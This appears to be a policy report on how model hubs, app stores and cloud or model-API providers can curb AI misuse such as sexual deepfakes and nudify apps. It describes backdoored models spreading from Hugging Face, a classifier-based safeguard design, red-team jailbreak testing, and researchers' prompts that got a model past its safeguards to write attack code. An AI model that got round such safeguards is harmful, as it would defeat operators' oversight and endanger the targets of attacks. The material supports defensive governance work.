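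Civitai tried softer measures before the ban. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) studied its "bounties", rewards that users offer for making a model or image. On some bounties for a real person's likeness, Civitai displayed a notice that limited use to non-sexual, non-commercial purposes and gave the person a way to request removal. The person had to make that request themselves, though they probably didn't know the page existed.

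In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all AI models of real people. By July, users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models covered in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* after Transformer sent it their addresses.

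Some of the activity may have moved to places with no moderator to contact. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked how often 4chan users mentioned tools and models, and found a brief rise in July and August 2025. The timing is consistent with activity moving there from Civitai, but the rise came after a two-month delay and was short, so it could have had other causes.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) provide the best evidence on whether deleted models stay unavailable. They collected 41 days of 4chan posts in early 2026. Of the models that users shared through one outside source, 63 percent had disappeared from their original hub at least once, yet people could still download them. They conclude that hubs should focus on preventing publication, because deleting a model later does much less.

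The 63 percent is not the share of deleted models that survive. Deleted models were bound to be common in other sources, because people have most reason to use those sources when the hub no longer has what they want. It would be more useful to list everything a hub removed and check how much of it an ordinary user can still get, but nobody seems to have done this. Forum studies also can't count the people who looked for a model after the ban, failed to find it and gave up.

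Banning models of named people also misses a large part of the harm. In Cui and colleagues' data, 55.8 percent of the sexual images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies put that share at 4.7 percent, but some of them covered a site that allowed only celebrities, so part of the apparent rise comes from studying different sites. A public hub is unlikely to hold a model of somebody's classmate, and newer tools need only one photograph of the person. Checks on Spaces and other image editors would do more for those victims than a ban on celebrity LoRAs.

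### How far a flagged model spreads

People also build on models before anyone removes them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, mostly for problems that had little to do with deepfakes. Some used a file format that can run hidden code when a program loads the file. Others had backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input.

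The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names, then used Hugging Face's records to find applications and fine-tuned versions (copies that someone has trained further).

| Where the flagged models turned up | Number |
|---|---|
| Places in public source code | over 21,000 |
| GitHub repositories | over 5,000 |
| Software packages | 185 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 419 |
| Spaces | over 1,200 |

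About 22 percent of the flagged models appeared in at least one project. One of them, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories, 82 Spaces and 24 fine-tuned versions. Nguyen and colleagues extracted recurring code patterns and found none that tried to check where a model came from or make it safe before loading it.

A flagged model may never have harmed anyone, since a harmless model can be stored in a risky file format. The count of fine-tuned versions is probably too low, because it depends on tags that link a model to its parent. The flagged models were still on the hub, so the study shows that warnings had little effect but doesn't estimate how much would remain available if the hub deleted them.

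Deleting a model would probably have wider effects than these numbers suggest. Many programs that name a model download it from Hugging Face during setup, so new installations would fail if the hub removed it, much as thousands of builds failed when left-pad disappeared from npm. But fine-tuned versions with their own weights would keep working, and so would the ready-made software images in five repositories that already contained the sentiment model. To deal with a dangerous model, a hub therefore also has to track the models derived from it and decide which of them have the same problem.

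### What it would take to replace a hub

Someone with a coding agent could build a respectable copy of Hugging Face's website, with accounts, search and model pages. Nvidia, which agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, says the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. The purchase price doesn't measure what it would cost to replace Hugging Face, but even if rebuilding the software cost $100 million, which is surely far too high an estimate now, that would be less than 1 percent of the price.

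The expense of serving files depends on their size. Barnett put the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. If bandwidth costs one cent per gigabyte, an illustrative price, each download costs $10, and 100,000 downloads cost $1 million. A LoRA of 200 megabytes, also an illustrative size, costs a fifth of a cent to send, so 100,000 downloads cost $200, which almost anyone could pay.

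| Part of a hub | What coding agents change | For a very large model | For a small LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Makes it nearly free | A minor part of the cost | Barely needed |
| Storage and bandwidth | Almost nothing | A serious expense | Trivial |
| Being found | Little | Essential for a wide audience | Unnecessary within a small group |
| Being trusted | Some help with scanning | Essential for most companies | Many users may not care |

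Hubs therefore have the least control over the files in the Civitai case. A company that wants a large model for its customers needs fast downloads and some assurance that the file is authentic, so it has good reason to stay on an established hub and follow its rules. A group that trades LoRAs of celebrities needs very little of what a hub provides and could manage without one even before coding agents existed.

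### How much is due to coding agents

Coding agents have contributed very little to the weakness so far. The people who moved 5,000 models to Hugging Face were uploading files they already had, and models already on people's disks can't be recalled. In the code-share formula, *s* is close to zero for that kind of upload, so even free code would barely change its cost.

Kamachee and colleagues compare two image generators from 2022, before coding agents were of much use. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April behind an API, and filtered its training data, users' requests and the images it returned. Some people still got sexual images out of it, but the researchers know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch off its filter, and modified versions soon became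 effective tools for making such images. The training data also differed, so open release may not account for the whole difference, but it is why Stability AI couldn't correct the problem afterwards.

They also found that misuse is concentrated in a few model families. On three adult forums, two families of open-weight video models accounted for about 86 percent of search hits for ten popular families, compared with 40 percent on three ordinary forums. On Civitai, the leading family accounted for 94 percent of adult videos and 91 percent of other videos, so its share of adult videos there reflected its general popularity. Either way, a few developers' decisions about training data and safeguards before release affect more misuse than thousands of later deletions.

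Agents may add more to the problem in future, because they make it easier to write the application around a model and can talk a beginner through installing one. *It Takes a Forum* found that 75 percent of requests for resources on 4chan were for tools to generate images independently. Some of the people making such requests could now ask an agent instead, if its provider allows it. AI also helps overseers. Bouchaud and Semenzin could check hundreds of Spaces because they used a language model to read the code.

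### What hubs still offer an overseer

Download counts let an overseer rank problems. A flagged model with 655,000 downloads deserves attention before one with 12. But the counts can mislead, because an automated system that downloads the same model every night can look like many users, and copies shared elsewhere aren't counted.

A hub also records lineage in tags that name the model another was derived from. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to find 419 fine-tuned versions of flagged models without opening their weights, and a hub could use them to warn everyone who built on a bad model. Nobody maintains that record once people exchange files privately.

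Victims and regulators benefit from having one place to send a notice, whereas a private group may have no one to receive it. Hugging Face's partial response to Transformer was disappointing, but people can at least write to the company and hold it to its published policy.

Friction matters most for Spaces. The people who sent those 1,081 requests had chosen a free tool in a browser, and some would surely not have installed a model on their own machine. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, made a similar point to Stokel-Walker about cyberattack models, saying that determined criminals can strip out safeguards themselves but that this is very different from giving everyone the result. Removing a model from a hub will usually fail to keep it from a capable and motivated group, but it probably reduces casual abuse more than the survival of copies suggests, though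 nobody has measured by how much.

### The law on hubs

Gorwa and Veale argued in 2024 that hubs fell between Europe's rules for platforms and its rules for AI. That gap has narrowed. The EU's Digital Services Act covers services that store material for their users, including models. A hub must give people a way to report illegal content, and it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about such content and doesn't act quickly. It has no general duty to search for illegal content. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have additional duties. Hugging Face, with 18 million users worldwide, probably doesn't reach that threshold, although the law can also count visitors without accounts.

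The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on those who develop or deploy AI. A hub might count as a distributor, but distributors' duties concern high-risk systems. The Act largely exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but its bans still apply to them. It also spares makers of open general-purpose models some paperwork unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Sexual deepfakes are becoming one of those prohibited uses. The Commission was unconvinced at first, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen thought existing law was enough, starting with the Digital Services Act, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince*. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* attributes the change to the backlash after people used X's chatbot Grok to sexualise photographs. In June 2026, Parliament gave its final approval to a ban on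 AI systems designed to make such images without consent, and on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had not yet formally adopted it when Bouchaud and Semenzin published their report in July.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the criticism that a ban on nudify apps will miss the point because the tools sit upstream on a hub. That seems right for bare model files, which may not count as AI systems at all, but it is less convincing for Spaces, where the hub hosts working apps. An image editor without safeguards closely resembles what the ban describes, and once it is illegal, anyone can notify the hub about it under the Digital Services Act. The ban and the Act together could therefore reach a hub that neither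 addresses very well alone.

France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the AI Forensics findings to the Commission, to the media regulator Arcom, and to Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining them (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

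Other rules target the images or the people who make them. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them without consent. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* mentions that Britain has taken steps against nudify apps. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown in it complains. The Act covers images, including fakes, so a woman who finds a model of herself on a hub probably can't use the law to get the model removed.

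## App stores

Apple and Google have more power than a model hub, because their operating systems control which apps a phone will install. A model hub can stop offering a file, but it can't control what people run on their own machines. A coding agent can write a new app in minutes, but the app still needs Apple's signature before an iPhone will install it.

### Who signs an app

An iPhone runs an app only if the app carries a valid signature, and every valid signature traces back to Apple. Apple signs the apps in its store and issues certificates that let developers test their apps or distribute them inside a company. The phone checks the signature when it installs the app and when the app runs. Someone who writes an app for their own iPhone can sign it with a free account, but the app stops opening after seven days unless they sign it again. A full developer account costs $99 a year.

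Delisting an app, like withdrawing a package from a registry, leaves installed copies working. Revoking the certificate used to sign an app can stop those copies too. In January 2019 Apple revoked a certificate that Facebook had used, against Apple's rules, to distribute a data-collecting app to the public. Facebook's internal apps stopped opening on its employees' phones until Apple restored the certificate a day later. Apple can also remotely disable apps installed from its store. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, said in 2008 that Apple would be "irresponsible not to have a lever like that".

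Android developers create their own signing keys, and the phone checks only that an update is signed with the same key as the version it replaces. Google reviews apps for its Play store, but users have long been able to accept a warning and install apps from elsewhere (sideloading). When Google removed an app from Play, the developer could still offer it on a website. Google could block known malware distributed this way, but often did not know who had made it.

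### Developer verification on Android

Google is now closing much of this gap by requiring developers to prove their identity and register their apps before Android phones will install them in the normal way. Google (2026) says the aim is to stop malicious actors from "hiding behind anonymity". The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). It will extend to every country from January 2027 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). The rule applies first to seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's store, and will reach all other sources, including websites, over several months.

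Verification applies to certified devices, meaning those that ship with Google's services. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, estimates that these make up more than 95 percent of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, 2026). Google says registered apps already account for over 99 percent of installs worldwide. Since that is a share of installs, many little-used apps could still be unregistered, and these may well include the apps that most concern an overseer.

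Google has made two exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government ID. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps, but they have to go through extra steps and wait 24 hours (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*). The wait makes it harder for a scammer to talk a victim through an installation in one phone call, but it also inconveniences everyone else.

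Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, argues that it "irrevocably blocks" people's right to run the software they choose. That is an overstatement because the programme has exceptions, but the campaign is right that Google gains a great deal of power. A developer who has never used Play will need Google's consent to reach ordinary users, and a government can ask Google to cancel a registration. Verification lets Google find a developer's other apps and examine them once someone discovers that one is harmful, but it doesn't show whether an app is harmful in the first place.

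### Rival stores in the European Union

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones, and people in the EU have been able to use them since March 2024. The Act lets Apple take proportionate steps to protect the phone's security, so Apple still checks and signs every app. This check, called notarisation, covers malware and basic safety, while the rival store makes most decisions about content. In February 2025 a store called AltStore PAL offered a pornography app, which Apple's own store would have refused. Apple had notarised the app but publicly objected to it.

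A few months later Apple withdrew its approval from iTorrent, a file-sharing app that AltStore PAL carried, and said it had to comply with sanctions rules. AltStore PAL had no objection to the app but could no longer distribute it. Oversight through Apple's content policy has therefore already weakened in the EU, but Apple can still stop an app's distribution by withdrawing its signature.

| | iPhone in most countries | iPhone in the EU | Android phone with Google's services |
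|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs an app | Apple, or a developer with Apple's certificate | The same | The developer |
| Rival stores | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| What an app needs to reach the public | Apple's full review | Apple's notarisation | A registered developer (worldwide from 2027) |
| Main exception | Apps for one's own phone or company | The same | Small hobby accounts, or a 24-hour wait |

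### Apps that undress people

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, found 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store (*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*). The 64 different apps (38 were in both stores) had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, of which the stores take up to 30 percent. After the group shared its list, Google removed 31 apps and Apple said it had removed 28.

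More investigations followed, and the stores responded each time by removing apps.

| Month in 2026 | What prompted the removals | What the stores removed |
|---|---|---|
| January | The group's first count, 64 apps | Google 31, Apple 28 |
| April | A second report by the group | Apple 15, Google 7 |
| July | Letters from San Francisco's city attorney about 13 apps | Apple several |
| October | 135 apps open to test accounts for a 13-year-old | Google an unstated number |
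| November | A network of over 400 apps and websites | Apple 19 |

IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports the April removals. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) describes how the stores' search suggestions and advertisements also led users to these apps. Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026) reports that the July letters demanded that both companies act, and Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026) reports that Apple's removals followed within about a day. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) describes the November network, and AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports Apple's 19 removals.

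Nobody seems to have tracked whether the particular apps removed in January came back. But by mid-April, less than three months after the removals, the group searching for nudify apps had easily found more.

The counts of 64 apps in January and 135 in October come from different searches, so they don't show that the number of apps doubled. The January search used terms such as "nudify" and a list of apps from CNBC. The October search, described in the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), tested the top 15 results for 14 terms on four accounts. The apps found in October averaged 41 million downloads (5.5 billion in total), compared with 11 million for those found in January. Many of the October apps are probably general photo and video editors that also undress people on request, so most of the downloads may have had nothing to do with nudity.

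For an app like that, requiring a filter may work better than removal. The Polish developer of a dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads told the group that its app shouldn't undress people. The developer said it released an Android version with stronger filters the same day but needed more time for the iPhone version. Removal leaves the unfiltered app on people's phones, and the Tech Transparency Project found in October that removed apps still worked on its test phones. Apple and Google can disable installed apps but seem to have chosen not to.

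Three days after the group asked Apple for comment on the October findings, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery". It also tightened its rules on hidden features and said it expels developers who add nudify features after review. Enforcing these rules requires testing apps repeatedly, because an app can change after approval.

### Sanctioned banks and a contested removal

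Both stores removed the app of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, after the United States imposed full blocking sanctions on it in April 2022. Three years later the app had not returned under its own name. Sberbank and other sanctioned banks released iPhone apps under other names, and Apple removed some of them within days. Even a brief listing could help Sberbank, which had more than 100 million customers who wanted its app. Copies of the original app that were already installed kept working. On Android, the bank could also offer the app on its own website, so the removal inconvenienced iPhone owners more.

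Apple's removal of ICEBlock, an iPhone app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, was much more controversial. Apple removed the app in October 2025 at the demand of Attorney General Pam Bondi, who said it put agents at risk. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, argued that it was protected speech, like an app that warns drivers of speed traps. The app was still off the App Store in December, when Aaron sued federal officials.

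*Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025) cites the Justice Department's requests for app removals as a way for government to censor speech through a private company, though it names no app. If officials had gone to court to ban ICEBlock, they would have had to answer First Amendment free-speech arguments. Apple could remove the app the same day without a hearing. That speed is useful against a banking app under sanctions, but it also makes app stores easy to misuse, and better coding agents do not reduce that risk.

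### When a new variant costs almost nothing

Removing an app from a store deters its developer only if making another is unprofitable. Suppose a variant of a removed app costs *F* to make and earns *r* a week. It pays for itself if it stays in the store for longer than

*F/r* weeks

If *r* is $1,000 a week, for example, a variant that costs $20,000 to build has to survive for 20 weeks to break even. If a coding agent cuts the cost to $200, it breaks even in about a day and a half. Removing the variant after two weeks would have left the developer with an $18,000 loss before, but now leaves a profit of $1,800. To prevent a profit, the store has to catch the app before publication or within hours.

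If the store expels the developer, and a new account and identity cost *A*, the variant has to earn *F* + *A* before it makes a profit. With an illustrative *A* of $5,000, the $200 variant has to survive for more than five weeks. As code gets cheaper, a store can therefore deter more by acting against developers than by removing one app at a time. This may turn out to be the main benefit of Google's verification.

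None of the investigations shows that coding agents wrote the nudify apps. Developers were publishing near-identical apps from templates long before coding agents, and the 400 apps and websites could have been made either way.

### Can reviewers keep up?

The number of new apps in Apple's store grew 30 percent in 2025 to nearly 600,000, after years of falling submissions, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*. TweakTown (2026) reports about 560,000 more in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the year will easily pass the 2016 record of 890,000. AppleInsider links the growth to AI coding tools, which let beginners build apps.

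Developers described App Store review delays of seven to 30 days or more in March 2026, compared with the usual one or two, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple's App Store, and Apple is fighting back*. Apple's own figures, given in *App Store Submissions Surge 84 Percent*, are about 200,000 submissions a week, an average review time of 1.5 days, and 90 percent of reviews finished within 48 hours. Both accounts could be true. If the slowest 10 percent of submissions took a week each and the rest took 21 hours, the average would still be about 1.5 days, but 20,000 submissions a week would be badly delayed.

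New apps are also a small share of what Apple reviews. The 560,000 come to about 21,500 a week, roughly a tenth of all submissions. Most of the others are presumably updates and second attempts. Apple handled nearly 150,000 submissions a week in 2024, so the total has grown by about a third, far less than the 84 percent in the headlines. Apple rejected about a quarter of submissions in 2024, more than 1.9 million. At the same rate, it would now reject around 50,000 a week.

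Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, has warned that the surge could strain Apple's resources and let malware through, according to TechSpot (2026). Apple is using AI to help with the extra work. Apple hasn't published a comparison of how many harmful apps passed review before and after the surge, which would be the best test of whether review has become less safe. The nudify apps are weak evidence of overload because at least one had been in the stores since 2024, before the surge began.

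### Apps that make other apps

Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading code that changes what they do. Without such a rule, a developer could submit one program for review and give users another. An app that writes and runs other apps also gives users unreviewed programs, by design, since Apple's reviewers can't see programs that users haven't asked for yet.

In mid-March 2026 Apple blocked updates to two such apps, Replit and Vibecode, without publicly explaining why. A third app, Anything, let users build small tools. Apple removed and restored it several times within a month.

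Apple also has a commercial reason to object, because it collects no commission on programs that people make for themselves. But there is a real oversight problem, because if an approved app can run anything its users describe, an overseer can learn little from its approval about what will run on the phone. The reversals over Anything suggest that Apple hasn't decided which apps of this kind to allow.

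### Software people make for themselves

Santo (2026), in *Vibe cloning all the things*, describes using Claude Code to replace two programs on a Mac. Building a simple video cutter took fifteen minutes. Replacing the features Santo needed from a $99 audio tool took one prompt and a few minutes of polishing. Store reviewers never see software like this, and removing the original from a store does not affect the replacement. An iPhone, unlike the Mac, would not have run either program without a signature.

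People can avoid signing by having an agent write a web app, which runs in the browser. On an iPhone, web apps can't connect to Bluetooth devices and can do little in the background. Apple also decides which features they get. In February 2024 it announced that web apps on the home screen would lose their app-like features in the EU, but reversed the decision within weeks, after developers complained and the European Commission asked questions. Web apps are still good enough for many purposes. The network found in November included nudify websites, which people could use without installing anything.

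There is little sign so far that people are leaving the app stores. According to TechSpot, App Store downloads rose by 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in the first part of 2026, while the number of new apps grew far faster. Most people seem to be installing the same apps they would have installed anyway, and many new apps attract few or no users.

Making an app also takes some judgement. nicoappel compares the App Store to a restaurant menu and personal software to learning to cook. An experienced developer can do well with a coding agent, while a beginner may end up with features that make no sense together. Agents have improved since nicoappel wrote this, but users still have to know what they want.

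Many clones are less useful than the original because they lack its users or data. An agent could write a map like ICEBlock's in an afternoon, but the app was useful because many people reported sightings to it. Boulos adds that software people make for themselves often needs access to a large platform, which can refuse it. Amazon, for example, blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Boulos works for Imbue, which makes AI agents, and so has an interest in easier access, but a homemade banking app is clearly useless if the bank won't connect to it. An image editor needs only a model, not other users or a bank's permission, so removing one from a store is far less effective against somebody who can build their own.

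### Age checks under state laws

Several US states are making app stores responsible for age checks. Senate Bill 2420 in Texas requires stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or buys something in one. Developers must say which of four age groups each app suits.

The Texas law was due to take effect in January 2026, but a federal judge blocked it in December 2025, ruling that it likely violated the First Amendment. He compared it to a law that "would require every bookstore to verify the age of every ..." (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). In late May the Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce the law during the appeal, and in July the Supreme Court declined to intervene (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). Neither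 order decided whether the law is constitutional.

The Fifth Circuit heard the case on Texas's age-check law in August. Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, reports that the outcome may depend on how the law defines an app store. If app stores are like bookstores, the law restricts access to speech, and such laws usually have to pass a stricter test than laws that regulate ordinary sales.

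Alabama's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Loeb & Loeb (2026), Utah and Louisiana postponed most or all of their laws to May and July 2027, and Utah gave up the state's power to enforce its law, so only private lawsuits remain. California's Digital Age Assurance Act instead relies on the age that the account holder enters when setting up a device, which intrudes less on privacy but is more error-prone.

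Under these laws, a store learns more about its customers but not about the apps. The Tech Transparency Project's test accounts for a 13-year-old could download dozens of nudify apps even with parental controls on, partly because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. In January, one app that produced nude videos on request was rated for ages 9 and up in Apple's store. Texas also asks developers to rate their apps, so a parent there could consent to an app based on a false rating. Since the duty falls on stores, a teenager can still visit a nudify website without passing the store's check.

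### Signing, defaults and single apps

Control over app signing and preinstalled software doesn't depend on code being expensive to write. To escape it, people need different phones or a different operating system. Huawei spent billions on its own replacement and still didn't keep its European customers. Lawmakers and courts can weaken this control much faster than coding agents can. The Digital Markets Act has already opened the iPhone to rival stores, and a later law could also limit notarisation. Anyone who plans to rely on signing therefore needs to know what each country's law allows Apple and Google to refuse.

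Removing a single app is less effective, and becomes even less so as variants get easier to build. It still works reasonably well against an app like ICEBlock, whose value depends on having many users in one place. If a tool is useful without other users, an overseer should expect to repeat the removal and record how soon an equivalent appears. If one appears within days, it is better to target the developer's account and the company that hosts the AI model behind the app.

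## Cloud services and model APIs

Companies sell two different services through cloud APIs. Some rent out machines in a data centre, often with AI chips, and the customer can run any software on them. Others run an AI model on their own machines and answer customers' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models this way. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both services.

| | Rented computing | Hosted model |
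|---|---|---|
| What the provider sees | Who pays, how many chips they use, how much data moves | The same kind of records, and every request and answer |
| What it mostly can't see | Which model the customer runs, and on what data | What the customer does with the answers |
| What it can stop | An account or a very large job | An account, a topic or a single request |
| What an expelled customer keeps | Software, data and model weights, if they have copies | Only the answers already received |

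The last row matters most for oversight. A cloud customer who is expelled can move their model to another data centre, but someone who loses access to Claude can't run it elsewhere because they never had the weights.

### What a computing provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that computing providers act as go-betweens for regulators and AI companies, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Providers would protect the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They already collect much of the information they would need, for billing and maintenance. They could probably use it to tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and to estimate how many calculations it used.

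Cloud providers could not tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, without reading the customer's code and files. They can easily close an account, but Heim and colleagues judged that, for the same reason, providers couldn't yet refuse to run one particular model. The researchers hope that "confidential computing", which lets a customer prove something about a job without revealing the rest of it, will eventually help.

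In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it did not read the customer's files. It looked at its own business records, found patterns of storage and AI use that supported parts of the story, and disabled some of the unit's services in September. The records were enough to confirm a suspicion, but reporters had to raise it first. The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved the data out and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

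### Customer checks for rented computing

"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers' identities. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, would apply similar rules to compute providers when a customer rents enough computing to train an advanced model. The provider would collect official identification and a general statement of purpose, then watch for signs of use that doesn't match it, such as training by a customer who claimed only to run models. Providers would also warn one another about customers who try to evade the checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would go further by requiring providers to deny unverified customers any computing above a threshold, and inspectors would check the providers' logs.

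The United States came fairly close to adopting such a rule. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders (Federal Register text on Justia, 2024). A second order, in October 2023, added a requirement to report foreign customers who train powerful models. Commerce combined the two in a proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would also apply to foreign resellers and let the department restrict malicious hackers' access.

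Commerce had not finalised the rule by March 2025, according to a summary in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). By then President Trump had revoked the second order.

Congress has meanwhile worked on a different gap in US export controls, which can stop a company from shipping an AI chip to China but don't clearly stop it from renting the chip to a Chinese customer over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to stop such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026), and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In late June the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

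These proposals mostly concern people who train new models. Heim and colleagues want to cover jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, to spare ordinary customers the paperwork. Running a finished model costs far less. A one-terabyte open-weight model fits in the memory of 16 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, that costs $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month, less than a thousandth of the cost of a $50 million training job. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary businesses would therefore miss somebody who rents a few machines to run a model that a hosted service refused to let them use.

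Customers can also split a job among several providers or use a provider in a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues consider the second problem serious enough that their scheme depends on other governments joining.

### Staged and verified access

Checks on a model API have to handle huge numbers of small, automated requests, as Ansari points out, while a customer training a model typically signs up for one long job. But the provider of a hosted model can read the requests, so it can base its decisions on what people ask for as well as who they are.

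A provider can release a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did in 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. The partners could use it to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. By early June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

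On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only approved partners could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

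Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine traffic. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic through resellers, to find attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions. Most of those sessions must be harmless. If one session in 10,000 were a real attack attempt (an illustrative rate) and the classifiers flagged 5 percent, they would flag 500 of every 10,000 sessions to catch one attempt. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is therefore more sensible than closing accounts, since closing 500 accounts would punish 499 innocent customers.

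Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to bypass the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that any provider can prevent jailbreaks completely and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can catch them. When it finds one, it can change the filter for every user at once, which Stability AI could not do after it released Stable Diffusion.

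By November, vetted access had become a routine part of the product. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are again the same model, and the safeguards lowered Fable's score on a test of scientific research tasks only slightly, from 75.3 to 74.6 percent. Liu reports in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

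Under these programmes, the provider still has to decide whom to trust. A verified security firm may have a dishonest employee, and a student with a legitimate project may have no organisation to vouch for them.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any power to require a licence, and a writer at Just Security argues that courts would quickly have blocked a licensing requirement that no law authorised.

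Ten days later the government took a much stronger step. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

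Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it responded to an order aimed at foreigners by switching both models off for everybody, including Americans. Identity checks like those Commerce had proposed for rented computing might have let Anthropic comply more narrowly, but they would also have made millions of ordinary users prove who they were.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the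 company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic wanted its product back in service, but its claims are specific enough for others to check.

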